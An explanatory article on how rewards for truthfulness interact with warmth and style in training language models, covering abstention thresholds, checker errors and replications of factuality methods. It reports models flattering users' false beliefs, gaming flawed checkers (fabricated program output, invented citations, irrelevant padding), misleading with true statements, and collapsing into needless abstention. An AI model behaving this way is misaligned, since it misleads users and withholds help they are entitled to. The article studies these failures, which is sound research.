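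Researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer tone, with instructions to keep its meaning and facts. They checked 50 of the rewrites. The five models they trained on the rewrites ranged from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract are well above the average of 7.43 for plain questions.

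The gap depended on what else the user wrote. It widened to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed deference or admiration. When the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. On their project page, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response". A multiplier that a developer calibrates on neutral questions could therefore be too low for a user who is upset.

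Several controls rule out simple explanations:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Their answers were shorter, at 734 characters on average against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.43 points to 6.99.
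- Three models trained on cold rewrites of the same replies ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better.

The cold control is less decisive than it looks because cold rewrites are direct and concise, so they resemble answers to factual test questions more than warm rewrites do. This fits the view of Shi, Mehreen and colleagues that most of the decline comes from the mismatch between training data and tests, not from warmth.

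Their objection doesn't apply to one further result. Ibrahim and colleagues also gave three unmodified models a standing instruction, before the conversation began, to be warm. Accuracy often fell, by as much as 14 points for one model when the user held a wrong belief, though the effect was smaller overall and less consistent than after training. A mismatch in the training data can't be the cause, because the models received no extra training. This is also the closest of their tests to a user picking "friendly" from a menu.

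Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They didn't test either approach, and they leave open whether a model can be both warm and accurate.

### Making truth itself a setting

Some designs let the user adjust truth as well as style. Controllable Preference Optimization, from 2024, puts the desired ratings for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into the prompt. HelpSteer, a dataset NVIDIA released in 2023, contains human ratings of answers for correctness alongside qualities such as verbosity. A model trained on it can take a target for each rating in its prompt. A developer would normally leave correctness at the maximum. But a model can only learn what a low rating means from answers with low ratings, so this training also teaches it to write incorrect answers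 on request.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, make a better case for an adjustable setting. A model is more confident of some facts than others, so a longer answer usually contains more errors. A doctor or lawyer may want only the facts that are nearly certain, while someone brainstorming may accept a few mistakes to get more material. The user therefore sets the minimum share of claims that must be correct, such as 80%, and the model should give as much information as it can while meeting that minimum.

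Truthfulness can be a constraint on each answer, with the user choosing what share of the claims must be correct. To teach a model to meet such targets, Gong and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write short biographies. GPT-4 split each biography into separate claims, and the Mistral model judged whether each claim was true or false. The researchers used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence in the claim. They deleted the claims with the lowest confidence until the share of correct ones reached the target, then had GPT-4 join the rest into a paragraph. They repeated this for targets from 10% to 100%, which produced 3,302 training examples about 450 people.

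They tested the result on 183 other people, checking claims against Wikipedia. The table shows how often an answer reached the requested level.

| Requested share of correct claims | Original model, no request | Original model, with request | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Training clearly helped, while asking the original model for more accuracy didn't. But the trained model still missed the requested accuracy level at least three-quarters of the time, so for now the setting is a preference that the model partly follows rather than a limit. A user who wanted 80% would have done better to request 100%, because at least 23.6% of those answers reached 80%, compared with 18.7% when the user asked for 80%. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of text, so larger models may follow the setting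 much better.

The argument for the setting is still reasonable. Lowering it allows claims the model is less sure of, but not claims it has identified as false, and the user has agreed to the risk. In the antibiotics example, the model could guess where it would otherwise say "I don't know", but the lower setting would give it no reason to prefer the warm false answer.

The weakness is that someone else who reads a biography written at the 80% setting can't tell that anyone chose that setting, or which fifth of the text might be wrong. If the model can rank its claims by confidence, it could mark the doubtful ones. A developer could also set a minimum accuracy level, so that users could still choose between caution and detail but couldn't turn accuracy off.

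### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, treats tone as adjustable and honesty as a higher-ranking rule. In February 2025, OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* described a warm, empathetic default style that could change. For the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that customization and personalization should never override any principle above the level of a "guideline", the weakest kind of rule. OpenAI encouraged, but didn't require, outside developers to follow the same policy.

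Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the February 2025 rule against lying as a user-level rule, which ranks above a guideline but which a user can explicitly override. Under that scheme, choosing a friendly personality from a menu shouldn't make the model promise that antibiotics cure colds, but a playwright can ask for a character who says so. Honesty is therefore close to a hard constraint on OpenAI's own style settings, but a default for users.

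On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and that the update removed much of the detailed style guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the order of authority is basically unchanged and that users can still explicitly override user-level rules. Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI counted passages about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity as style. The objection applies to any system that protects values and lets users adjust style, because someone has to decide which qualities are values and which are style.

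Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models comes closer to treating honesty as fixed. Honesty isn't on its short list of hard constraints, but the constitution says it should work much like one and rules out even white lies. Companies that build on Claude can give it a different name and personality, but they can't use the persona to make it drop its principles. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as an account of character and virtue.

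Both documents describe intended behaviour, but neither gives a reward formula. A company can state in writing that honesty ranks above tone and still train on a weighted sum, as OpenAI's account of the 2025 sycophancy problem suggests it did. An outsider could check whether the ranking holds in practice by asking the same factual questions at every style setting, including questions from users who are upset or mistaken, and comparing the error rates.

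## What correctness costs in helpfulness

An assistant could pass that kind of check by answering every question with "I don't know". Its error rate would be zero at every style setting, but it would be useless. Training that protects truth can also make a model less helpful in milder ways. The model may abstain on questions it would have got right, or leave out true details. Its answers may become duller, less relevant or longer than users want. In NVIDIA's maths experiment, for example, the gate raised accuracy but left more answers over the length limit. The model may also get worse at unrelated tasks such as programming.

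Some of these losses follow from the rule that combines the scores. Others come from the checker, the KL penalty, the training algorithm or gaps in the model's knowledge, and changing the rule wouldn't remove them.

### When answering is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −k. If the model has a chance q of being right, answering earns, on average,

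q − k · (1 − q).

This beats the 0 for abstaining only if

q > k/(1 + k).

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above a 50% chance of being right, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. As the penalty grows without limit, the threshold approaches 100%, and the best policy is to stay silent whenever there is any doubt.

The incentive to abstain depends only on the gaps between the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive as no penalty and 75% credit for abstaining. KnowRL's rewards of 2, 1 and −1 imply a confidence threshold of 67% for answering. In the antibiotics example, a correct answer and an abstention both get full marks for truth,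 so if truth is the only reward, the threshold is 100%.

How many correct answers a model gives up depends on how well it can distinguish them from its wrong ones, not on the threshold alone. If it could do this perfectly, every q would be 0 or 1, and any positive penalty would lead it to give all its correct answers and abstain on the rest. A model that is right 60% of the time but can't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones answers everything at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 3 it answers nothing and loses all its correct answers.

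Real models are somewhere in between. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o's confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor of whether it would abstain as the alternatives, such as the difficulty of the question. Models seem to have some self-knowledge that a reward could draw on in training.

### How the four rules set the threshold

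Each of the four rules for combining truth and style implies some threshold for answering. Suppose that a warm answer has a style score of 0.6 whether or not it is true, and that "I don't know" again scores 1 for truth and 0 for style. With a truth weight of 1 and a style weight of b, answering earns q + 0.6b on average under the weighted sum and q · (1 + 0.6b) under the gate. Abstaining earns 1 under both. Setting the KL penalty aside, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above these levels:

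| Style weight | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 76.9% |
| 1 | 40% | 62.5% |
| 2 | always answer | 45.5% |
| 3 | always answer | 35.7% |

A higher style weight encourages guessing under both rules, because abstaining earns nothing for style. The gate's guarantee that a higher style weight never produces more false answers doesn't hold here, because the model can't tell its true answers from its false ones. It can only attempt the question or abstain, and a bigger bonus for correct answers makes attempting more attractive.

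Under a constraint with multiplier λ, the threshold is 1 − 0.6b/λ. If the developer doubles the style weight, training doubles λ to stay within the limit, so the threshold stays the same. But the threshold does depend on the mix of questions. Suppose the limit is 5% and the model is certain of 80 questions out of 100 and 75% sure of the other 20. It can answer all 100 because it will get only about five wrong. If it is 75% sure of every question, it can answer only 20.

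If truth has strict priority, the threshold for answering is 100% confidence whatever the style weight, because any risk of a false answer lowers the average truth score. This assumes that abstentions get full marks for truth. If they scored 0, like wrong answers, the model would have to guess every time to maximize its truth score.

### Correct answers lost in practice

The experiments in *TruthRL* measure the price of abstention fairly directly. The researchers trained two small models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on it and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents to consult. One reward used the three values from the first section (1, 0 and −1), and the other gave −1 to abstentions as well. These are averages over the four test sets:

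| Model | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no documents | Two values | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama 8B, no documents | Three values | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 8B, documents | Two values | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama 8B, documents | Three values | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen 7B, no documents | Two values | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 7B, no documents | Three values | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
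| Qwen 7B, documents | Two values | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 7B, documents | Three values | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The three-valued reward lowered the share of questions answered correctly by 6 to 10 percentage points and the share answered wrongly by 29 to 58 points. If models trained on the two rewards have roughly the same knowledge, between 12% and 22% of the answers withheld under the three-valued reward would have been correct. Under that reward, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%, so most of the abstentions were the better choice.

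The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. The results for the Llama model on CRAG, with documents, show how the price rises:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and only 1.1 points of correct ones. Raising it again to 75% removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of correct ones. About 63% of the answers dropped in that second step would have been right, which fits the theory well, because a model whose threshold moves from 50% to 75% should drop exactly the answers in which its confidence is between those two values.

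The researchers consider a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining the best choice, but they judged the models by a score with the same weights (correct answers minus wrong ones). If an abstention is instead worth half a correct answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores slightly higher, at 51.6 against 49.2.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

The right penalty depends on the use. A wrong guess at what an acronym stands for does little harm, while a wrong figure for the capacity of a lift could be dangerous. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, therefore propose writing a confidence target into each test question. The instructions might ask for an answer only if the model is more than 75% confident, and explain that a mistake costs 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For a target t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which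 is the threshold formula turned round. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

When the penalty for errors is hidden, whether a bold or a cautious model does best depends on how large the penalty turns out to be. When the penalty is stated, a single model can do best whether it is small or large by adjusting its caution, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration. An auditor can test for this by comparing error rates at different stated penalties, without asking the model to give its confidence as a number.

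In their later paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four models that were leading at the start of 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, with the scoring stated in the prompt. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The researchers also tried a simple remedy on the same models. Each model answers every question twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention the scoring. The shares of wrong answers follow from the paper's scores at penalties of 0 and 1.

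| Model | Correct, before | Correct, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Gemini lost one correct answer for about every two errors it avoided, and GPT-5 lost one for about every four. At a penalty of 1, every model's score improved, but accuracy fell for all of them, which gives developers who compete on accuracy a reason to leave the remedy out.

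Two smaller OpenAI models show how much of this loss is a matter of choice. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When both were prompted to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini. Declining to answer had lowered GPT-5-mini's share of correct answers by about 6 points and its share of wrong answers by 56, and users could still get the missing correct answers by asking for a guess.

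### Training a model to follow the target

Stating a confidence target in a test doesn't teach a model to follow it. An earlier attempt to train a model to do so failed, and its error rate hardly changed with the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the normalization in Group Relative Policy Optimization. Most groups of sampled answers contain no more than two different rewards. If a group consists of wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the spread of the rewards cancels out the size of the penalty, so the update is the same whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9.

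He and colleagues still subtract the group's average but no longer divide by the spread. Without that division, a few groups with very high targets can dominate the training, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%. They therefore multiply all three rewards by a factor that shrinks as the target rises. At a target of 90%, for example, rewards of 1, 0 and −9 become 0.1, 0 and −0.9. The ratio between the rewards is unchanged, so the threshold stays at 90%. They phase the scaling in because applying it in full from the start left the model unable to distinguish the targets.

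Across eight tests, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the resulting 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still about 9 points below the highest target.

The shortfall was concentrated in obscure facts. The model met every target on easy school mathematics, but on a version of SimpleQA it fell short by 38 points, averaged over all the targets. That was barely better than the 39-point shortfall of a model with no training in abstention. A reward can set the threshold, but it can't give the model a way to know which half-remembered facts are wrong. On questions like these, a strict target mostly fails to make the answers more correct, and lowering the style weight wouldn't help either.

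### When training collapses into silence

A model can also learn to abstain far more often than its reward justifies. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount c between them for a safe fallback such as "I don't know". Attempting a task is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of success is above c. In a maze where the fallback was to walk to an easily reached safe square, ordinary training worked only for a narrow range of c. At c = 0.1, the policy stopped using the safe square, while at 0.3 and above it always went there and never solved the maze again. Similarly, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model abstained on every maths problem with c = 0.4.

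Once a model abstains 99.9% of the time, almost every sample is the same, so the update that could train it to answer again shrinks towards zero. The fault is in the optimization, since the rewards are still ordered correctly, with success above abstention and abstention above error.

Arora and colleagues replace the average reward with

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log P(no error).

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so an objective that uses it maintains the pressure to succeed even when success is rare. With this objective, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 21% of the problems and abstained on 58%. A 4-billion-parameter model was also trained to follow different levels of caution. On problems from the AIME competition, its most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, and correct answers fell by only 3.1 points compared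 with the setting that rewards success alone.

However, the new objective isn't equivalent to the old one. If the model has a chance q of getting a question right, and q is below c, the ideal policy under the new objective still attempts the question with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q). With c at 0.8 and q at 0.1, that is 22% of the time, whereas maximising the average reward would mean never attempting it. In principle, the method protects against collapse but leads to some extra guessing.

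Caution can increase success. In the game Minesweeper, giving a model half credit for surviving without finishing the board cut its errors from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised its wins from 67.4% to 77.4%. Arora and colleagues suggest that safer moves kept the model in positions it could still win from.

### Leaving out true details

A model can reduce its risk of error by making fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance of being entirely true, and one with five claims has a 77% chance. A checker that fails the whole answer for a single error therefore favours short answers, even if the checker itself never makes a mistake.

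A gated reward for detail can push the other way, but how far depends on what the model knows. Suppose the truth score is 1 if every claim is true and 0 otherwise, each claim adds 0.1 to the style score up to a maximum of 1, and both weights are 1. When claims are 99% reliable, the best length is ten claims, where the style score reaches its maximum. At 93%, the best length is four claims. At 90%, the best answer makes no claims, because it always scores 1, while a one-claim answer scores 1.1 nine times out of ten and zero otherwise, averaging 0.99.

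Chen, Asai and colleagues tested a whole-answer check that gives no reward for detail, which they call Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward). They took prompts that call for facts from real conversations with OpenAI's models and stored up to ten relevant web pages for each prompt in advance. A 32-billion-parameter model checks each answer against the most relevant passages. Answers such as "I don't know" earn the full reward of 1.

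Training reduced the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6. Correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in false claims. The average biography still contained about five false claims. Further training with a reward that requires zero false claims would presumably have led the model to cut more, and those cuts might have removed more correct claims.

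On short questions, the same model learned to abstain. It declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about well-known and obscure subjects. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% and correct ones from about 20% to 18%, so the model lost one correct answer for about every 18 errors it avoided. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, it abstained 27.5% of the time and lost one correct answer for about every five errors avoided. When the prompt didn't allow abstention, it was slightly more accurate on both tests than before training, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

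### What the KL penalty protects

Binary RAR gives the same reward to a full correct answer, a short correct answer and "I don't know". The best policy under this reward, according to the threshold formula, is to abstain unless certain. The trained model still answered 45% of the PopQA questions and got 60% of those wrong, so something other than the reward kept it answering.

Chen and colleagues credit the KL penalty with keeping answers informative. In the comparison described in the first section, answers became short and uninformative when the penalty's weight, β, was only 0.001. The reward couldn't prevent this, because a nearly empty answer passes the check more reliably than a full one. The penalty protects detail only indirectly, by preserving the reference model's behavior, so it would protect padding as readily as useful detail.

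The penalty was probably only part of the explanation. The main 8-billion-parameter model was trained at β = 0.001, which is far too weak to keep an unsure model from abstaining under the formula for the ideal policy. Suppose the model can only choose between attempting a question, with a 90% chance of being right, and abstaining. Abstaining earns 0.1 more reward on average than attempting, which multiplies its odds by exp(0.1/0.001), or exp(100). Training must have stopped far short of that ideal policy.

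Chen and colleagues stopped a training run if the model lost more than 10% on any of their ten tests of general usefulness. That was a sensible precaution, but the small losses they report therefore reflect this limit as well as the reward. A developer who wants detailed answers could directly reward detail in those that pass the truthfulness check, instead of relying on a weak penalty and stopping training at the right time.

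### Duller and less relevant answers

The choice of reward had a large effect on how much people might like the answers. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to general requests, the original 8-billion-parameter model scored 54.7. It scored 53.9 after training with Binary RAR and 42.2 after training with a graded reward equal to the share of claims that the evidence supports.

A model can raise a graded score without removing any errors. An answer with eight correct claims out of ten scores 0.8, and adding ten correct but pointless claims raises the score to 0.9. Under a whole-answer check, the two errors would still reduce the reward to 0, so padding wouldn't help. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained on the graded reward wrote vaguer, more general text. This is consistent with the results of another graded reward, which led to irrelevant facts about immigration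 law.

Quality still fell when Chen and colleagues made the reward binary, giving a reward of 1 to any answer with at least half its claims supported and 0 otherwise. Rewarding the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict made answers less relevant, and asking the checker for a rating from 0 to 10 led the model to write in whatever style the checker preferred. The loss of quality in these experiments therefore seems to come mainly from how the checker scores truth, not from giving truth priority.

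The two runs may not have stopped at comparable points, because the model trained on the graded reward ended 23% below its starting score on AlpacaEval, far beyond the 10% limit. Other researchers also need to check claims that a method avoids the trade-off. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model, on a smaller budget, with a reward reported to increase both precision and detail, detail fell.

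### Skills outside the training questions

Training a model to be truthful about facts could damage abilities that the truth score doesn't measure. Binary RAR did little such damage. The larger model's average over the ten tests, which include maths, programming and following instructions, rose from 61.6 to 62.2, while the smaller model's fell from 58.7 to 58.2. With the graded reward, the averages fell to 59.6 and 57.5. The new confidence-target training also did little harm. When required to answer every question, He and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained on correctness alone.

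The way a model learns to abstain can matter more than how heavily the reward penalizes errors. *TruthRL* compares its three-valued reward with R-Tuning, which uses no reward and trains the model to imitate correct answers to questions it can answer and to reply "I don't know" to the rest. Both methods used factual questions for training, and the models were then tested on school mathematics. The original model solved 83.0% of the problems, and the one trained with the three-valued reward solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%. The R-Tuning model solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. Its 6.4% error rate was the lowest of the three because it had stopped attempting problems that the original model could usually solve.

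## When the truth score itself is wrong

A weighted sum, a gate, strict priority and a constraint all rely on the truth score that a checker gives an answer, and that score can be wrong. Suppose the checker in the antibiotics example always marks the warm false answer as true, perhaps because it sounds like a kind doctor. All four answers then have a truth score of 1, and the false one has the best style.

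Under a weighted sum or a gate, the false answer scores 1 + b, where b is the style weight, and the warm true one scores 1 + 0.6b, so the false answer scores higher whenever b is positive. Under strict priority, all the answers tie on truth, and the false one ranks highest on style. Under a constraint, the measured false-answer rate is zero, so the multiplier falls to zero and training maximizes style alone. All four rules lead to the same ideal policy at β = 0.5, provided strict priority applies the KL penalty to the style objective.

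| Style weight | False answers, gate with a correct checker | False answers, any rule with the fooled checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 53.0% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 76.3% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 89.2% |

With a correct checker and a style weight of 3, even the plain weighted sum did better than this, giving false answers 52.9% of the time. The developer would also have no warning, because the model would look perfectly truthful on every measurement.

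### Random errors and errors that a model can learn

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the pattern of the errors matters more than how often they occur. If a checker errs at random, the average gap in truth score between a true answer and a false one shrinks from 1 to

1 − (share of false answers accepted) − (share of true answers rejected).

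Suppose a checker accepts 10% of false answers and rejects 20% of true ones, counting "I don't know" as true. The gap between its acceptance rates for true and false answers is then 0.7. In a weighted sum with both weights at 1, this is equivalent to cutting the truth weight to 0.7, and it raises the false-answer rate from 13.3% to 21.8%. With the gate, the rate rises from 2.0% to 5.2%. The warm true answer still ranks first under the gate at every style weight. This would change only if the checker accepted the false answer more than 60% as often as true ones.

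Random errors can make a constraint impossible to meet. With this checker, a model that never gave a false answer would have a measured false-answer rate of 20%, so under a 5% limit the multiplier would keep rising forever. A developer who knows both error rates can correct for them. If the real rate is f, the measured rate is 0.2 + 0.7f, so a limit of 23.5% on the measured rate is equivalent to a limit of 5% on the real one.

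Some models can learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% correct, compared to 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage at a much lower rate. Suppose 75% of a model's answers are true, all with a style score of 0.6, and the checker catches every false answer except those with an invented citation. These exceptions make up one in 50 false answers, or 0.5% of all answers, and have a style score of 1. With the gate and β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives answers with invented citations less than 1% of the time at a style weight of 0, 26.7% at a style weight of 1, and 99.9% at a style weight of 3. If the checker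 instead accepted a random 2% of all false answers, the ideal policy would almost never give a false answer. The style reward causes the harm here because it favors the undetected false answers over true ones.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such flaws into a checker for arithmetic problems. Making random errors or consistently rejecting correct answers in one format mostly just delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write something that looked like a program and then make up its output. Very few answers contained the trigger word at the start of training, so an audit at that point would have found almost nothing wrong.

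Some natural errors are less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that accept some wrong programs, where the wrong programs look like honest attempts and share no obvious trick. According to Gupta and Joshi, the errors inflated the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems. Many factual mistakes are probably like this. For example, the model has no pattern to learn from a wrong date that the checker's documents don't mention. But falsehoods that users want to hear do share a pattern, which the style score rewards.

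Errors also depend on the type of checker. On one set of maths problems in the review, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. Long factual answers usually need a language model as the checker, so they may be more exposed to the dangerous error of accepting wrong answers.

### Five factuality methods, retrained

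The October 2026 replication by Amatya and colleagues is the best available test of whether training on these scores makes models more truthful. It covers five methods:

- FLAME first trains the model on its own answers to factual questions, so that it doesn't learn to state things it doesn't know. It then trains the model to prefer answers with a higher share of supported claims.
- FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable, and makes the desirable ones more likely.
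- KnowRL uses the rewards of 2, 1 and −1 from the first section, plus scores for format and for the facts in the model's reasoning.
- FactGRPO is the three-part reward by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues from the first section.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, writes the estimate into the prompt, and rewards the model for acting on it.

Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original setup but could not fully reproduce the results of any. They confirmed FLAME's gain in factuality but not the claim that it preserves helpfulness. Its win rate against ordinary training on AlpacaEval was 37.7%, compared with the published 51.2%. They had to use substitutes for unreleased reward models and a newer judge, which may explain part of the difference.

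KnowRL's published gain reproduced, but it is weak evidence of greater truthfulness. The released model scored 5.7% on SimpleQA, up from 2.0%, on a measure that counts only attempted questions. It declined to answer 93% of the questions, and its correct answers fell from nine out of 500 to two.

The researchers then used all five methods to train the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ran the same tests on each result. The first two columns of figures give the share of short questions answered correctly. The others give the share of claims in long answers that web searches support, before and after irrelevant claims are removed. Alpaca-Fact is a set of general requests for facts.

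| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | Biographies | Biographies, filtered | Alpaca-Fact | Alpaca-Fact, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
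| FAITH | 4.9% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

No method was significantly better overall than the untrained model, although two individual gains were significant. FAITH improved its filtered score on biographies, but its biographies averaged three words each. FactGRPO gained 0.017 on a filtered score that combines accuracy with coverage, but this gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised the target for a complete biography from 20 supported claims to 23.

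Amatya and colleagues blame the rewards, which they found to favour format, length or brevity. FAITH learned from short reference answers, and its own answers became shorter to match. KnowRL's answers grew longer and less precise. FLAME's reward gave the untrained model's answers higher scores than the trained model's.

FactGRPO's reward rises when a model adds true but irrelevant claims. When the researchers asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, a model trained without the reward's relevance term said it had no information and then described the Shaolin Temple in China, earning 0.84 for factuality. Adding the term barely changed the results, probably because it is worth at most 0.1. The reward clearly failed to remove such padding, which appeared in 36% of biographies, as mentioned in the first section. But it may not have caused much of it, because the share was as high as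 46% among the other methods that wrote long answers.

Excluding FAITH's very short answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web searches lowered the share by about 20 points for the methods that wrote at length, and changed the ranking of the methods. A rule that requires 90% of claims to be supported could therefore be much stricter with one set of documents than with another.

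The study has limits. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, on a small model, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Some methods also got much less training than in the original work, and FactGRPO got about a tenth of its published steps. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand to test the automatic checker. Where the two agreed with each other, their labels matched 97% of the checker's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. The study also left out Binary RAR, the whole-answer check by Chen and colleagues. The results are good evidence against taking published gains at face value, but they don't show that training for factuality can't work.

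### True claims that mislead

Another possible reply to the person with a cold is "People who take antibiotics for a cold usually feel better within two weeks." This is true because colds usually go away by then anyway. But most readers would take it to mean that antibiotics work, and a checker that compares claims with evidence would probably not flag it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) calls misleading people with true statements "paltering", and lists it with empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims as behaviors that flawed rewards can encourage.

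Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, measured how badly checkers handle this. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, split each into events, and had a language model retell the events in a different order. In one original summary, a man's violence leads to a breakup, and the woman then goes out with someone else. The reordered version puts the outing before the violence, so the outing appears to have provoked it.

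They then measured how often a checker scored the accurate version above a misleading one, where guessing would give 50%. FactScore, which checks claims one at a time, did so 50.5% of the time. The same language model reached 64.2% when it judged the whole text, the best result among the existing checkers they tried. These were small or older models, and current ones may do much better, but a checker that scores each claim separately can't detect a false impression created by the order of the claims.

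Omissions cause a similar problem. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between language models, notes that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading. If an answer gave the correct maximum dose for a painkiller but omitted the warning that this dose is too high for people with liver disease, it would still get a full truth score.

Truth scores also tend to ignore confidence. A model that guesses a date correctly usually gets the same score as a model that reliably gets it right, even if it presents the guess as certain. Over many questions, a model that states everything with equal confidence could score as well as one that marks its doubtful claims, although only the second model's answers show readers what to double-check.

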